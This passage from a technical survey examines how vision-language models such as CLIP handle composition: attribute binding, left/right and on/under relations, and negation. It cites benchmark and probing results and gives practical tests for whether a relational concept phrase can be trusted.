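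Winoground's 400 examples are too few for firm conclusions about particular relations. ARO (attribution, relation and order), introduced in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, is a much larger test. Several models scored at or below chance on it. Two of ARO's four tasks concern word order. Each photograph in these tasks comes with its real caption and four shuffled versions, such as one with only the nouns and adjectives moved, according to *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (2023).

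Shuffled captions are often not proper English, so a model can reject them without looking at the photograph. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this kind of weakness in all the recent composition tests they examined. Models with no access to the images outperformed the best vision-language models. They built a new test by using a language model to write fluent, sensible wrong captions, then refining the dataset to reduce the remaining text cues. On this test, earlier training methods for composition helped far less than researchers had thought.

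*Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) still shows a difference between the tests. Its CLIP variant, MACCO, improved on CLIP by 21.9% on ARO's order tasks but by an average of 8.3% on SugarCrepe. Winoground avoids the shortcut because each caption is right once and wrong once, so a model that always favours the more natural sentence fails every example.

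### Binding within and between CLIP's encoders

A model may score low on these tests because its encoder doesn't represent the arrangement or because the matching step doesn't use it. Compositional probing can help tell these causes apart. A researcher freezes the encoder, trains a small classifier to read a relation or binding from its activations, and tests the classifier on combinations that weren't in its training data. If the test reused the training combinations, the classifier could pass by learning "red cube" as a single pattern, without separating colour from shape.

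Researchers usually test binding, the linking of attributes to the right objects, with colours and shapes. In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2024), Lewis and colleagues tested CLIP on controlled scenes with two objects and found that it struggled with binding, especially in new combinations. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) point out in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* that this experiment tests binding and generalisation together, and they try to find where the binding is lost.

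CLIP was shown pictures of two objects and had to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. It was right 50 to 56% of the time on three synthetic datasets. For each type of object, one linear classifier was then trained to predict the object's colour from the image vector alone, and another from the caption vector. On CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with simple shapes, the image classifiers were 96% accurate and the caption classifiers 100% accurate on colour-object pairs held out from training. Both vectors therefore encode which colour belongs to which object, but the cosine similarity between them hardly reflects it.

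A single learned matrix A recovers much of what the matching loses:

score = (image vector) · A (caption vector)

Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear transformation of CLIP's text embeddings on correct and permuted captions, without changing either encoder. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, from 63% to 82% on ARO's relation task, and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions. The method can repair a CLIP-based vocabulary with little compute, though it slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary classification.

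The 12% accuracy expected from guessing one of eight colours is too weak a baseline for judging the high probe scores. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise every attribute without linking it to an object. Linear classifiers still reached 66% accuracy on these image vectors and 85% on the caption vectors. In the follow-up, *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) used untrained encoders and could still identify objects with 71% accuracy from images and 60% from captions, compared with 96% and 100% for CLIP. Training improves the scores, but by much less than a comparison with guessing suggests.

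Uselis and colleagues also found that CLIP's vector for a two-object scene is roughly the sum of a vector for each object. When they subtracted both object vectors from the image vector, the accuracy of identifying the objects fell to 1%. Accuracy was 92% when they subtracted vectors with shuffled identities, so the loss came from removing the right objects and not from disturbing the vector in general. But they again measured accuracy with a classifier they had trained, so the experiment shows that the vector contains the binding information, not that CLIP uses it to match captions.

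They then tried to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of the colours and shapes. For new combinations, the predicted image vectors identified the right objects less than 20% of the time, although they usually identified the individual colours and shapes. Uselis and colleagues infer that CLIP learns a separate code for each combination, so its two encoders have no shared rule for new ones. This may be part of the explanation, but the success of a single matrix suggests that the two encoders' codes have much in common.

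Such models can learn binding. Uselis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic scenes, and the transformers handled unseen objects almost perfectly once training covered enough combinations. Products of concept vectors best described the transformers' vectors, which is also the form that worked for detecting whether two patches belong to the same object.

### Left and right

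Spatial relations are the clearest case of information that is decodable but unused. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten image-text encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, on photographs in which one object is on, under, left of or right of another. Given a pair of photographs and a caption with "left" or "right", the encoders chose the correct photograph 50.2% of the time on average.

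To check whether the vectors contain the relation, they compared each photograph I with its mirror image FI:

z⁻(I) = ½ [z(I) − z(FI)]

Here z is the image vector, and z⁻ is the part of it that changes sign when the picture is flipped. A linear classifier on z⁻ could tell left from right with 77 to 99% accuracy, depending on the encoder. The vector therefore contains the relation, but CLIP's own score doesn't depend on it, so the classifier's accuracy alone doesn't show that "cup left of book" would work as a concept.

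Rewording a phrase such as "cup left of book" is unlikely to help. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions for each of ten encoders, and accuracy stayed close to chance for nine of them. Training on more relational captions didn't help either. They trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch, some with a true relation in every caption, and the average accuracy was still 50%. "On" and "under" worked better for some encoders, with accuracies between 51% and 73%. "Cup on book" is therefore a somewhat better candidate than "cup left of book", although gravity and physical support may provide extra clues.

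The result for left and right doesn't extend to all images. In cluttered photographs, linear classifiers could hardly recover the relation from the vector. In artificial pictures with two objects pasted on a plain background, the vector showed whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but for nine of the encoders it didn't show which object was in which position. Failed probes need controls too, since the classifier may be too weak. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou therefore planted an artificial signal as weak as the one they were looking for, and their nonlinear classifiers detected it at least 97.8% of the time.

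The encoders' patches still contained the missing relation, so Mostajabdaveh and Zhou compute it from them. If patch j has horizontal position x_j and vector p_j, and t(A) and t(B) are the text vectors for the two object names, the score for "A left of B" is, apart from a scaling factor,

(1/N) × sum over j of x_j p_j · [t(B) − t(A)]

This score is high when the patches that match B lie further right than those that match A. On 118,287 COCO photographs, it raised accuracy from 51–53% to 81–96% when the comparison images had the same kinds of objects in the reverse arrangement.

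This score is useful in an explanation because a user can check each object's position separately. The same method can score "cup above book" using vertical positions. But it can't score "cup on book", because "on" requires contact, which a weighted sum over positions can't detect. The score also assigns one average position to each named object, so a second cup in the picture can make it misleading.

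### "A dog" and "no dog"

Negation causes a worse error, because a model can score a wrong description above the correct one. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduced NegBench, a set of 79,000 examples. In one task, a model chooses among four descriptions that differ in what they affirm or deny. On the VOC2007 photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description was affirmative and 3% when it was a negation.

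Guessing would give 25%, so 3% is a sign of a systematic error. If a photograph shows a dog, a description that wrongly says it does not show a dog still contains the word "dog". If CLIP mostly ignores the "not", it will score this description higher than one that correctly says the photograph does not show a cat.

A bottleneck that includes the phrase "no stripes" would probably score zebras higher on it than horses. The final layer could still classify the animals correctly by giving that score a negative weight for "horse". The explanation would then present the absence of stripes as evidence against a horse, when the model is actually using their presence. It is safer to include only "striped" and let the final layer give it a negative weight for "horse".

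Training on negated captions helps only partly. ConCLIP, a variant trained for negation, gives negated captions almost the same embedding whatever object they negate. When Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on millions of generated captions with varied negations, its accuracy on the COCO questions rose from 39% to 54%. Without this training, larger encoders and newer ones such as SigLIP were no better than the original CLIP. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) still describes negation in such models as unresolved.

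General vision-language models, which generate answers, also have trouble with negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) turned existing questions about images into negated ones, and 20 models did much worse on them than on the originals. Performance first fell and then rose with model size, so the strongest current models may handle "no stripes" considerably better than the models tested.

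### Encoders and generative models on the same test

Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, compared both kinds of model on the same captions. They took facts from annotated photographs, such as "The sofa is in the living room", and replaced one object or relation to make a false version. They balanced the examples until three text-only models scored at chance. People got about 94% right. The table shows results for captions built from objects and relations. The loss is the share of this accuracy that disappears when the same fact is part of a longer caption.

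| Model | Kind | Short statements | Loss in full caption | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | Encoder | 68.9% | 3.6% | 81.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | Encoder | 74.8% | 3.9% | 84.4% |
| PE-CLIP | Encoder | 72.9% | −3.1% | 88.2% |
| Gemma3-12B | Generative | 85.8% | 0.9% | 91.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Generative | 88.4% | 1.1% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Generative | 89.4% | −0.3% | 94.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. The generative models are clearly better, and since they are small open models, the strongest models of 2026 may do better still. But the figures combine errors about objects with errors about relations. The false versions also replace a word and never swap the two objects, so a model could do well and still confuse "cup on book" with "book on cup".

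SugarCrepe scores alone can be misleading about how well a model handles composition. Of the six CLIP variants trained for composition, CE-CLIP improved most on SugarCrepe, but its average loss in full captions across all caption types was larger than ordinary CLIP's (3.7% against 2.3%).

Gandhi and colleagues score a phrase by asking a generative model whether an image shows it and taking the probability of "yes". A bottleneck could use this probability as its concept score, but this would take more computation than using an encoder. An encoder computes one vector per image and compares it with thousands of stored phrases, while a generative model has to process every combination of image and phrase.

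### What a generated label is based on

A generative model can also label the training images for a bottleneck, but a correct label may come from the surroundings. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied this with parts of animals and people. Their main model, LLaVA, uses CLIP's image encoder. For each patch on a cat's tail, they ranked all the words in the model's vocabulary by how well they matched the patch's activations, and scored the word "tail" as

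1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

A word ranked eighth out of 32,000 scores about 0.8. Takishita and colleagues kept the best patch for each part, and on that measure the models averaged 0.8 or more.

The researchers then blocked attention so that the patches on the tail received no information from the rest of the image. Blocking it in the language model alone made little difference, so CLIP's encoder normally supplies most of the information needed to identify the part. Blocking it in both caused a large drop in performance, but when they blocked it only in the encoder, the language model recovered much of the loss using the other patches.

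A model that can infer a tail from the rest of the cat is useful for captions but less reliable for labelling, because it could report a tail that is hidden, though Takishita and colleagues didn't test this. The models that gave a bicycle's usual number of wheels made a similar mistake. CLIP's text encoder was much worse than LLaVA at naming the parts, even though both rely on the same kind of image features. A low CLIP score for "tail" can therefore be a failure of the text encoder.

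Labelling errors matter more when a relation is rare. Suppose "cup on book" is true of 200 out of 10,000 images, and a labeller is right 90% of the time, whether or not the relation is present. It labels 180 of the 200 images as positive, but also 980 of the others, so only 16% of the positive labels are right. If the errors are mostly images with a cup next to a book, a concept detector trained on these labels will largely learn to detect that both objects are present. Overall accuracy would still be 90%, so a developer needs to check the positive labels separately.

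### When to trust a relational phrase

A developer can test "cup on book" with photographs of the same cup and book in both arrangements. The score for "cup on book" minus the score for "book on cup" should be positive when the cup is on the book and negative when the book is on the cup. Random scores would pass for a quarter of such pairs, so the test needs many pairs. It should also include objects that weren't used to choose the phrase. If the vocabulary contains only one of the two phrases, that phrase must also score higher on the photograph it describes than on the photograph of the reverse arrangement, and CLIP often fails this test.

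Mirroring each photograph is a quick alternative for testing left and right. The developer should repeat the test with the opposite caption, because an encoder may score unflipped photographs higher whatever the caption says. In one of Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's tests of vertical relations, CLIP scored the original above its mirror image 68.9% of the time with the correct caption and 66.0% with the wrong one.

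These tests show only that the score changes with the relation. To find out whether a decision depends on the relation, one must also swap the cup and the book, as with the nose and mouth earlier, and check whether the class score changes. For a post-hoc explanation, the class score must come from the network being explained, not from CLIP.
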